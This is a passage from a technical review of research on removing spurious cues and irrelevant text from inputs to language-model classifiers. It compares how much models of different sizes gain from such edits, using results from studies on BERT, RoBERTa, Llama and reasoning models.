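repaired = (*c* + *g*)/2 and broken = (*c* − *g*)/2.

If an edit changes 20% of predictions in a two-label task and raises accuracy by 1 point, it turns 10.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.5% from right to wrong. With more than two labels, some changes replace one wrong answer with another, so the researcher has to count the corrections and new errors directly.

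In Yang's results for Mixtral on PromptRobust, rewriting probably corrected many errors and introduced many new ones. Before rewriting, the model identified 65% of the positive reviews, and 90% of the reviews it called positive were positive. After rewriting, those figures were 91% and 64%. If positive and negative reviews were equally common, the share of negative reviews that it mislabelled rose from about 7% to about 51%. Yang and colleagues noticed that the models often rewrote sentences that weren't explicitly negative in a more neutral or positive tone. This would correct errors on positive reviews and introduce errors on negative ones, whether or not the model had relied on any spurious cue.

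O'Brien and colleagues found a similar imbalance with BERT. Rewriting corrected far more mistakes than it introduced on positive and neutral texts, but introduced slightly more than it corrected on negative ones. In toxicity classification, it helped only with harmless texts. A rewriter that makes everything more polite could produce this result.

### Testing why a larger model gains more

If a larger model gains more from an edit, it may be because it handles odd text better, such as sentences with stray letters or missing words, so the edit breaks fewer of its correct answers. Researchers can test this by deleting as many words from each text as the real edit does, but choosing them at random, and comparing the effects.

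In the invented example, suppose that random deletion repairs no answers and breaks as many as the real edit does. It then lowers accuracy by 2.4 points for the small model and 0.45 for the large one. Accuracy is higher with the real edit than with random deletion by 3 points for the small model and 2 for the large one, so the small model benefits more from the choice of words to remove, even though it seemed to gain less.

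O'Brien's random edits allow a rough version of this comparison, although they inserted and substituted words instead of deleting them. The edits hurt T5 and Falcon more than BERT, so the larger models weren't more tolerant of odd text here. Paraphrasing beat random substitution by 5.3 points for both BERT and T5. T5's smaller gain from paraphrasing might therefore come from its greater sensitivity to changed wording, rather than from it having fewer errors that a good rewrite could fix.

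Bao and colleagues also tested random deletion, but only on BERT-base. When they added a copy of the text with random words removed, instead of the simplified version, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on MR and 0.8 on SST-2. This makes it unlikely that just any second version of the text would have helped, but a test on one model can't show how the effect varies with size.

Deleting suspected cues may not be as disruptive as deleting the same number of random words, or may be more so. Anschütz and colleagues found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how much of a sentence had changed and how many classifiers changed their predictions. In Italian texts, changes to single words altered at least as many predictions as changes to whole phrases. The randomly deleted words should therefore match the suspected cues in part of speech and frequency as well as number.

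A model that makes more errors has more to gain from rewriting. This favours the small model on ordinary tests but can favour the large one on tests where it does worse, as OPT-13B did with Tang's trigger word. Dividing the net gain by the number of original errors corrects for this, and in Bao's results it removes nearly all of the difference between the models. A difference remains in O'Brien's sentiment results, where rewriting towards the training texts reduced BERT's errors by 11% and T5's by 4%.

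Every classifier should receive the same edited texts, so that differences in editor quality don't affect the comparison. But even a shared editor's own predictions can influence the classifier through the edits. When O'Brien's rewriter was used to detect toxicity directly, it scored 71.8% on the shifted texts, while BERT scored 61.1% after those texts were rewritten to resemble the training texts. Such a rewriter could help BERT by making a harmless text sound more clearly harmless, without removing a spurious cue.

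An edit that leaves the cue in place can test whether removing the cue caused the gain. For the restaurant reviews, NormNet could replace the same noun phrases as before except "coffee". If the gain on reviews that mention coffee stayed the same, removing "coffee" couldn't have caused it. A second version could replace only "coffee", which is close to deleting a cue identified beforehand. If the model had relied on the word, this edit should correct errors on neutral and negative opinions of coffee. It might also make some correct answers wrong on positive opinions, where the cue had helped.

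To test the inference about size, one could run both versions on BERT-base and BERT-large and count corrected errors separately from new ones. If BERT-large relies more on "coffee" than BERT-base does, replacing only that word should correct a larger share of BERT-large's errors on reviews where "coffee" points to the wrong label. That difference should disappear when the edit leaves "coffee" in place.

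## Deleting words already identified as cues

An editor has to know that "coffee" is a cue before replacing only that word in a set of restaurant reviews. Several studies first search for such words. Some then delete them from the texts that a model classifies, and others correct its training examples. Most of the gains come from changing the training data, so they are hard to compare with gains from editing a model's input.

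### Telling genuine words from spurious ones

A classifier of film reviews may react to both "great" and "Spielberg". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, call "great" a genuine token, because it affects the sentiment, and "Spielberg" a spurious one. They search for spurious tokens in three steps:

1. They run a fine-tuned BERT on a set of texts and record each word's attention score, which is the weight the word gets in the summary that BERT classifies. They average the scores over all the texts and subtract a penalty for rare words.
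2. They run the same model on texts from another source and look for words that matter only in the first set. "Great" matters in reviews of all kinds, but "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews.
3. They replace each remaining word with synonyms. "Delicious" looks suspicious after the second step, because it matters only in reviews of food, but a model that understands it should react to "tasty" in the same way. If the replacement hardly changes the model's accuracy, the word comes off the list.

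In a complaint about a product that failed to keep home-made bread fresh, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed BERT's classification from negative to positive. The substitutions in the third step can be flawed, however. "Keep loaf I made fresh" is bad English, so BERT may have reacted to the grammar. Another example treated "ipod" as a synonym for "iPhone", although they are different products.

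Wang and colleagues asked three crowd workers whether each listed word determined the sentiment of sentences that contained it. Among the top 50 words from the film reviews in SST-2, the share that workers judged spurious rose from 2% after the first step to 32% after the third. It rose from 18% to 56% for Yelp reviews, and from 78% to 100% for Amazon kitchen reviews, where the list included many brand names, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". Without this check, deleting all 50 words from the film reviews would have meant that about two thirds of the deleted words were ones people considered important to the sentiment.

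### Masking the words in training and at test time

Wang and colleagues then masked only the words that people had confirmed as spurious, in the training texts, the test texts or both. In one experiment, they trained BERT on film, kitchen or electronics reviews and tested it on one of the other two kinds. In another, BERT had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most of the surgeons in the training data were men and most of the other physicians were women, so gendered words such as "she" and "his" became cues.

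| Cue words masked | Reviews of another kind, average of six pairs (%) | Biographies of men (%) | Biographies of women (%) | All biographies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 85.5 | 94.0 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| In test texts | 85.5 | 92.3 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| In training texts | 86.0 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| In both | 86.0 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 97.3 |

On the six pairs of review datasets, masking at test time changed accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.11 points, while masking in training changed it by between −0.17 and +1.37 points. The test-time result is weak evidence against test-time editing because the cues were words typical of the training data. A model trained on kitchen reviews may rely on "Cuisinart", but film reviews rarely contain the word, so there is almost nothing to mask.

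Kitchen reviews that contain the cue words provide a better test. On these, masking the words at test time corrected 18% of BERT's errors but raised its accuracy only from 99.15% to 99.21%. (The paper prints the 18% as 0.18 next to percentages, but BERT made too few errors for it to mean 0.18%.) BERT had misclassified 0.85% of these reviews, so the corrections alone would have raised accuracy by about 0.15 points. The net gain was 0.06 points, so masking must have introduced new errors in about 0.09% of the reviews. That is about three new errors for every five corrected, even though people had checked the list of words.

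Masking during training corrected 24% of the errors but introduced as many new ones. Some of those corrections would probably have happened without masking, because a retrained model rarely makes exactly the same errors as the original.

In the biographies, masking at test time narrowed the gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 4.1, but only by lowering accuracy for both. Masking the words in both training and test texts brought overall accuracy almost back to its original level but left a gap of 4.6 points, so most of the original gap probably came from something other than the masked words. All these experiments used BERT, so they don't compare model sizes.

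### Why a correlation doesn't prove reliance

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores are an uncertain guide to what a model relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead use an experiment in *UNMASK*. They first give GPT-4o small batches of unlabeled MultiNLI pairs and ask it for patterns that might work as shortcuts. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair. For example, one line is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never". The program then repairs or discards faulty code and merges near-duplicates, which leaves 172 of the 625 proposals.

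The program then tests each pattern against each label with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing a connection at least as strong if the two were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if no pattern were related to any label. So the program applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It ranks the 516 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which the probability is no more than 0.05 × *k*/516. Only the first *k* results count as discoveries, and they must pass again on pairs the program set aside. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns that scored best for strength, frequency and precision.

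Ravuru and Srivastava measure the strength of a connection by its odds ratio. About 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs. The odds of contradiction are therefore about 1.13 to 1 with a negation word and 0.39 to 1 without, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. Their introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but according to their tables it covers all 21 words.

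An odds ratio, like the score of a partial-input baseline, describes the dataset, not any model trained on it. One model may answer "contradiction" because it recognises "never", while another reaches the same answer by comparing the two sentences. To test whether a model uses a pattern, the program has GPT-4o rewrite pairs so that the pattern disappears but the label stays correct. The line of Python confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the rewritten pair's label without seeing the original label. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for that label falls. It counts the pattern as used if the average fall is more than 3 points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

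| Pattern in MultiNLI | Label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
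| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

By this test, BERT-base uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base uses six. Both models react to negation words in general. Both also learned from the same dataset, but removing the pattern with "there" and "no" lowered only BERT's probability for "contradiction". This is the best evidence that a correlation in the data doesn't prove a model relies on it. The two models are about the same size, so the difference probably comes from pre-training.

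Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, as one that neither model uses. This example is much weaker. They had only 27 usable pairs for it, and BERT's average fall was almost as large as for negation words in general, so the test may have been too small to detect an effect.

The falls may also be misleading. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten NLI pairs and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the rewrites changed the label, a model that judged every pair perfectly would show an average fall of up to 10 points without using any cue. Other rewrites may leave part of the cue in place. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't among the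 21 words.

In the last stage, the same lines of Python help correct the models' training. The best method for HANS was a variant of the product of experts that Sanh and colleagues used, with a helper model that receives only the patterns. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. For a dataset of online comments, in which many of the patterns were names of religious or ethnic groups, the best method was to retrain only the models' final layer, on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without each pattern. Accuracy on the group of comments that each model handled worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Before these corrections, RoBERTa was well ahead of BERT on HANS but slightly behind on the comments, so a model can be less susceptible than another to one kind of cue and more susceptible to a different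 kind.

### The hazard of masking a word that matters

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main hazard of masking with the sentence "The movie I saw last night is so excellent." A program that masks the most influential words will remove "excellent", because it goes with favourable reviews and contributes heavily to the model's prediction. The sentence could then just as well have ended in "dull", so no model of any size can recover the reviewer's opinion. As with deleting "not", a wrong answer then doesn't prove that the model had relied on a shortcut.

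Li and colleagues train a model to make similar predictions for a text with and without its most influential words. The "hard" version masks these words in every training text. In the "soft" version, the chance of masking depends on how confidently a helper model can predict the label from those words alone. The hard version raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.4% but lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.6 points. The soft version reached 68.6% on HANS without lowering accuracy on MultiNLI.

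However, soft masking wouldn't reliably protect "excellent". A helper model given only this word would confidently predict a favourable review, so the method would probably mask it. Li and colleagues tested only tasks that compare two texts, where a single word rarely determines the answer.

Rewriting a text, instead of just deleting words, can avoid mistaking a meaningful word for a shortcut if the rewrite keeps the meaning. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied their program to film reviews, it found patterns of words such as "superb" and "excellent", with an average odds ratio of about 5. They had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns, and BERT used none of them by their criteria. Removing a pattern changed the probability of the label by less than 1 point on average, because GPT-4o, which rewrote the reviews, had to preserve the sentiment and so expressed the praise in other words.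 If the program had simply deleted "excellent", BERT's prediction would probably have changed much more, and they might have mistaken the word for a shortcut.

Another option is to intervene inside the model instead of editing the text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews as cues and traced their influence to particular attention heads. These heads shifted the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching them off reduced the effect of the names.

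### Correcting the training data

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, had GPT-2 write new NLI pairs and filtered them with Gardner and colleagues' *z*-statistic. Before each batch of pairs, the filter lists the features most strongly tied to each label in the dataset so far, then rejects any pair that would strengthen one of those ties. The features include words, word pairs, length and word overlap. After GPT-2 had trained on SNLI, the filter rejected about 85% of GPT-2's pairs, because the model had learned the cues too. Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further to avoid those cues.

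For the larger models, they used a version of SNLI in which both the original and new pairs were filtered. For MultiNLI, they kept all the original pairs and added filtered ones, which nearly doubled the dataset. The table shows average accuracy over five difficult test sets, including HANS. The BERT-base averages combine results that the paper reports separately.

| Model | Original training data (%) | Corrected training data (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
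|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 72.0 | 75.8 | 3.8 | 14% |
| RoBERTa-base | 78.9 | 81.2 | 2.30 | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.2 | 83.4 | 1.23 | 7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 82.9 | 84.1 | 1.13 | 7% |

The larger models gained less, even relative to the number of errors they had made. But only the two RoBERTa models belong to the same family, and the ALBERT result comes from a single run. ALBERT-xxlarge also has fewer parameters than RoBERTa-large.

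Wu and colleagues' check on GPT-2's labels may also explain part of the decline. They kept a new pair only if a RoBERTa-large model, trained on the original data, confidently agreed with its label. RoBERTa-large could therefore already handle the added pairs, and had less to learn from them than a smaller model did. The gains were almost equal on the hard part of SNLI, the only one of the five tests for which they had also filtered the original training pairs. RoBERTa-base gained 1.69 points and RoBERTa-large 1.48, removing about 9% of each model's errors.

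Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, kept the original examples but changed how much each one counted in training. In the SNLI training data, 2,368 pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. For each label to have a third of the total weight among these pairs, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Serrano and colleagues searched for the weights that came closest to this balance for 3,866 words at once.

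The average distance from an equal share fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 in QQP, the dataset of question pairs from Quora. In MultiNLI, where the imbalance was already small, the average distance rose from 0.022 to 0.084, so MultiNLI was left out of the later tests.

To test RoBERTa-large for remaining bias, the researchers compared test items that pair a suspect word with its usual label to items that pair it with another label. They calculated how likely the accuracy on the usual items would be if the model's errors fell at random across both groups. For SNLI, this probability was at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ after ordinary training and at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ after training with the new weights. For QQP, it was at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ after reweighting. Only QNLI, a question-answering dataset with weak evidence of bias from the start, showed no clear bias after reweighting. Older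 networks without pre-training remained biased on all three datasets, so pre-training can't be the only cause.

Serrano and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bias persisted. First, giving 13 examples more weight doesn't make them more varied, so the model still has little from which to learn how "nobody" is used outside contradictions. If Sagawa and colleagues are right, a large model could also just memorise those examples. Second, balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced. In SNLI, the average imbalance of 200 randomly chosen word pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122, so a model could still learn the old correlation through the pairs.

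These probabilities measure how strong the evidence for bias is, not how large the bias is, so they don't show how much of it reweighting removed. Some of the remaining difference may also come from the test items. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal what someone's favourite thing is, so an entailed hypothesis that contains "favorite" is likely to be odd, and a model may get it wrong for that reason.

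### From gains in training to gains at test time

Deleting cue words from a test text doesn't change the model's weights, so it helps only to the extent that the model has already learned to use the remaining text. Retraining on corrected data can teach the model to use parts of the text that it had neglected.

Deleting a cue and retraining on balanced data could therefore help different models most. Suppose that a director's name appeared in positive reviews during training but appears equally often in positive and negative test reviews. A small model that has learned only the name scores 50%, with or without the name in the review. A large model has also learned to use the rest of the review, but the name sometimes overrides that evidence, so it scores 80% with the name and 90% without it. Retraining both models on balanced data might raise the small one to 75% and the large one to 91%.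 In this invented case, deleting the name helps the large model more (10 points against none), while retraining helps the small model more (25 points against 11).

Wu and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether larger models gain more or less from having cues removed. Finding out would require removing the cues from the test inputs of models trained on the *original* data.

Recent work suggests that a model may already have learned much of what it needs to classify text without relying on a cue, even if it isn't retrained. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to change the cue in a text, for example by replacing one director's name with another. They then take a weighted average of the classifier's predictions across the versions. If a review gets a 0.9 probability of being favourable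 with a popular director's name and 0.3 with an unpopular one, equal weights give 0.6 whichever name the reviewer wrote. This method performed better than other test-time remedies and nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the cue was balanced.

Choosing the weights is difficult, however. Matton and colleagues prove that the best predictor that ignores the cue is an average of this kind, but its weights depend on the training data. In general, one can't work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test texts. Two models trained on different data may therefore need different weights for the same edited texts, and using the same weights for both could favour one for reasons unrelated to size.

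## Irrelevant text in prompts, and what removing it gains

Deleting a spurious cue can lower a model's accuracy, because the cue sometimes points to the right answer. Other words do harm without favouring any answer. If an arithmetic problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples mentions that Liz has four peaches, a model may add the peaches to the total. Text of this kind is a distractor, which means that it has no bearing on the question and doesn't go with any label in the data. (The distractor tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize are something else, easier tasks that a model does instead of the real one.)

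The effect of a distractor is easier to measure than that of a cue, because researchers can give a model the same question with and without the extra text. The accuracy the model loses when the text is present is what a perfect editor would recover by removing it. A larger model can therefore gain more from editing than a smaller one only if distractors reduce its accuracy more.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

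*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with 100 school arithmetic problems. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't change the answer.

They tested two OpenAI models on 4,000 altered problems. Each prompt contained one solved example, with the solution written as a chain of thought, as a series of smaller problems ("least-to-most") or as a Python program. They also tested adding an instruction that began "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information".

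| Model and prompt | Original problems (%) | Sentence added (%) | Sentence and instruction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |

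The instruction recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy for both models with chain-of-thought prompts, and less with the other prompts. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one worked better, raising code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they resembled the rest of the problem. With chain-of-thought prompts, code-davinci-002 scored 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it wasn't. Sentences about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also did more harm than sentences about a stranger. A common error was using the irrelevant number in the calculation.

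The losses may be exaggerated because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. If they used code-davinci-002 to choose the problems, as in most of their tests, its high scores on the originals include some lucky successes that any change of wording could undo. This may partly explain why its scores fell more than text-davinci-003's. The two models also differ in training, and the study gives no parameter counts, so the comparison isn't evidence about size.

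### Letting the model edit its own prompt

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, removed the irrelevant text instead of telling the model to ignore it. They argue that a transformer gives some weight to nearly everything in its input, and that a word's presence in the prompt makes it more likely to appear in the answer. When a few sentences about either Saratoga or Sunnyvale preceded a question about where a politician was born, three models answered with the city in those sentences.

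In their method, the model first rewrites the prompt, keeping only the useful text and the question. It then answers from the rewritten prompt alone. In one arithmetic problem about sweets, the rewriting step removed the sentence "Max has 1000 more books than Mary", which had led the model to a wrong answer.

All the main tests used LLaMA-2-70B-chat for both steps. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3% on Shi's problems with distractors on the same topic, and by about 12 points with random distractors. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text did not consistently improve accuracy.

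The gain was larger on trivia questions to which the researchers had added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure":

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question with opinion | 62.8 |
| With an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 |
| Rewritten prompt together with the original | 74.5 |
| Rewritten prompt alone | 80.3 |
| Question without opinion | 82.0 |

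Rewriting the prompt recovered about 90% of the loss, but only when the model could no longer see the original. A user's opinion points to an answer, as a spurious cue does, so it isn't strictly a distractor. Even when told to answer without bias, the model scored 92% if the user had suggested the right answer and 38% if the user had suggested a wrong one. Removing opinions therefore removes helpful suggestions as well as harmful ones. Two of the three kinds of opinion in the test pushed the model away from the right answer, so the test favours removal. If users' guesses were usually right, removing them would improve accuracy much less and could even lower it.

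Weston and Sukhbaatar tested only one model, so their results don't show how the gain depends on model size. They noticed that weaker models sometimes made mistakes even when copying long texts, so a larger model that edits its own prompts could gain more simply because it edits better.

### Dropping whole passages

Irrelevant text is a bigger problem when a program fills the prompt with search results, because only one of them may contain the answer. *END* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the useless passages partway through the model's processing ("early noise dropping"). The method splits the text into chunks, attaches the question to each and runs them through the model's first 13 layers. A simple classifier, trained on 1,000 questions with labelled passages, then scores each chunk from the model's internal state at that point. The model answers using only the 30% of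 chunks with the highest scores.

One of their tests asks for a password, such as the one for Jack's green wooden Benz phone. Twelve other passages can match up to four of the five details, for instance by giving the password for Jack's green wooden Benz *laptop*. Llama 3 8B scored 100% when the other passages shared none of the details, but 7% when they shared four.

The table gives results with all the passages and after dropping some of them. For the three sets of real questions, the score is F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the reference answer.

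| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, four shared details (accuracy, %) | 7 → 68 | 52 → 79 | 25 → 78 |
| Natural Questions, easy distractors | 69.4 → 69.8 | 70.2 → 67.8 | 61.8 → 57.5 |
| Natural Questions, hard distractors | 58.2 → 61.5 | 55.4 → 59.1 | 48.6 → 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, hard distractors | 37.8 → 37.3 | 35.7 → 36.9 | 35.6 → 37.2 |

Jin and colleagues report an overall improvement of more than 10%, but most of it comes from the artificial password task. On the real questions, dropping passages helped in five of nine comparisons and hurt in four, and the average gain was 0.3 points.

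Mistral's loss on the easy distractors is puzzling because the classifier had kept the right passage almost every time. Jin and colleagues suggest that F1 doesn't fully capture the method's advantage. Another possibility is that some of the dropped passages were useful even though they didn't contain the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes text that helped in this way. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its top answers included "Spanish". The sentence about Russia gives no information about Argentina, but it shows that the answer should be the name of a language. Random words and text on an unrelated topic, however, slightly reduced the model's support for the correct answer.

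Jin and colleagues also examined Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, compared with 32 in the 8B model. Useful and useless passages became distinguishable at about the same depth in both models, between layers 10 and 15, so the method can skip a larger share of the 70B model's work on passages it drops. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, it cut the 70B model's running time by 39% and the 8B model's by 29%. They didn't measure the 70B model's accuracy with the method, so whether it also gained more accuracy than the 8B model is unknown.

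### Deleting words that seem unimportant

Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, directly compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but they deleted words to save money rather than to remove distractors. A BERT model with 110 million parameters scores each token's importance, and the program keeps a fixed percentage of the tokens, choosing the highest-scoring ones and leaving them in their original order. "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" might become "movie good liked much".

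The table shows accuracy with one of their two scoring methods, GlobEnc:

| Text kept | Sentiment, 8B (%) | Sentiment, 70B (%) | Questions, 8B (%) | Questions, 70B (%) | Arithmetic, 8B (%) | Arithmetic, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.9 | 95.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 | 78.6 | 91.9 |
| 80% | 94.2 | 94.8 | 79.8 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 66.9 |
| 50% | 92.1 | 93.8 | 71.6 | 81.6 | 14.6 | 23.1 |

Neither the 8B nor the 70B model gained from deletion on any of these tasks, so the study compares only their losses. Raiyan and colleagues tested four ways of choosing which words to delete, each at three deletion rates, giving 12 comparisons per task. The 70B model lost fewer points than the 8B model in 11 of the 12 comparisons on question answering and 8 on arithmetic, but only 4 on sentiment. With half the text deleted in arithmetic, the 70B model lost more points (68.8 against 64.0) but kept a larger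 share of its original accuracy (25% against 19%).

Raiyan and colleagues explain the collapse in arithmetic with an upper limit on the harm from deleting *q* tokens:

harm ≤ *C* · (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + (*γ*/2) · *q*(*q* − 1).

The first term covers the harm that each deletion does alone, and *C* converts importance scores into harm. The second covers the extra harm when two tokens are missing together, which is at most *γ* for each pair. Deleting 10 tokens creates 45 such pairs and deleting 20 creates 190, so the second term soon dominates in tasks where words depend heavily on one another. For example, a number in an arithmetic problem is useless without the word for what it counts. The limit assumes that BERT's scores reflect which tokens matter for a much larger model's performance. Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check this or estimate *C* and *γ*.

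They also deleted words at random. On sentiment, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.1% with a random 80% of the text and 95.6% with the 80% that GlobEnc rated most important. On arithmetic, it scored 37% with the random selection and 72% with GlobEnc's, so the choice of words mattered far more for arithmetic than for sentiment.

### Does reasoning protect a model?

A model that reasons before answering could notice that a sentence is irrelevant and ignore it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones at judging answers. They tested four influences: distracting text, the order of the options, a false claim that most people favour a wrong answer, and a false appeal to authority. They conclude that reasoning models are still susceptible to all four, but are more robust than ordinary models on factual questions.

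Two pairs of models allow a comparison at roughly constant size. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B is a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B. These are the shares of judgments that stayed the same after the researchers added a false claim:

| Unchanged judgments (%) | Majority claim, maths | Majority claim, chemistry | Authority claim, maths | Authority claim, chemistry |
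|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76 | 74 | 51 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82 | 82 | 92 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 55 | 46 | 27 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 48 | 47 | 34 | 42 |

DeepSeek-R1 was more stable than its ordinary counterpart in all four columns, but R1-70B was less stable than Llama in three of them. The advantage on factual questions therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1, at least for these two kinds of claim. Both kinds suggest a particular answer, so they are more like the opinions in Weston and Sukhbaatar's test than like an irrelevant detail, such as peaches in a problem about apples.

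Reasoning models also had their own weakness, in that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made them more likely to choose the second. The phrase has no bearing on which option is better, but it resembles what these models write when they reconsider an answer.

### Errors and asides in a half-finished solution

Irrelevant text can also appear in the reasoning itself. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to an arithmetic problem and asked them to finish it. The models ranged from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model got 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration, plus the unaltered versions.

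Robustness here is accuracy with the altered steps divided by accuracy with the correct ones. The slope in the table is how much this ratio rises for each tenfold increase in parameters. The other columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three models from one developer.

| Alteration | Slope, all 13 models | Ministral 3B | Ministral 8B | Mistral Large (675B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
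| A wrong equation | 0.194 | −58 | −29 | −8 |
| A switch of units | 0.065 | −33 | −6 | −1 |
| Missing steps | 0.031 | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| A false belief attributed to the problem's author | 0.026 | −7 | −2 | −1 |
| Extra, redundant remarks | 0.006 | −6 | +3 | −1 |

A slope of 0.194 means that a model ten times as large keeps about 19 points more of its accuracy when the steps contain a wrong equation. With redundant remarks, the advantage is less than one point. The exact slopes are uncertain because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to rely on size estimates, of up to 2 trillion parameters, for five models whose developers don't disclose the size. The Mistral results don't depend on those estimates and show the same large advantage for bigger models when an equation is wrong.

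An editor that restored the correct steps would recover these losses, so smaller models would gain more from it. Correcting the wrong equation would raise Ministral 3B's score by 58 points and Mistral Large's by 8, but that repairs an error in relevant text. Of the five alterations, only the redundant remarks are distractors. Removing them would raise the 3B model's score by 6 points and Mistral Large's by 1, but lower the 8B model's by 3.

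The test with redundant remarks was too easy for its small slope to show that size is unimportant for handling distractors. In the paper's example, the altered text already contains the answer, that Rachel is 19, and adds that 19 is her favourite number. The unaltered steps probably also revealed more than those in the other four tests, since Ministral 3B scored 99% with them, compared with 78% to 86% in the others. Larger models had almost no room to do better. A harder test would put the remarks into a solution that stops well before the answer, and would use numbers that lead to a wrong result if a model includes them in the calculation.

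## What models still get right when the meaning has been removed

Removing distracting words leaves everything a reader needs for the task. Other experiments delete or scramble what a reader needs and measure how much accuracy the model keeps. If a model still labels a text correctly when people can't make sense of it, the model may be relying on spurious cues. But it may also have memorised the test item or worked out the missing words from the ones that remain.

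### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened texts as far as they could without changing a model's answer. Their procedure, called input reduction, works as follows:

1. For each word, estimate how far the model's confidence in its original answer would fall without that word.
2. Delete the word with the smallest fall.
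3. Repeat with the shortened text, and stop before the answer changes.

In symbols, the importance of word *x*ᵢ in a text *x* is

*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ),

where *f* is the model's probability for its original answer *y*, and *x*₋ᵢ is the text without the word.

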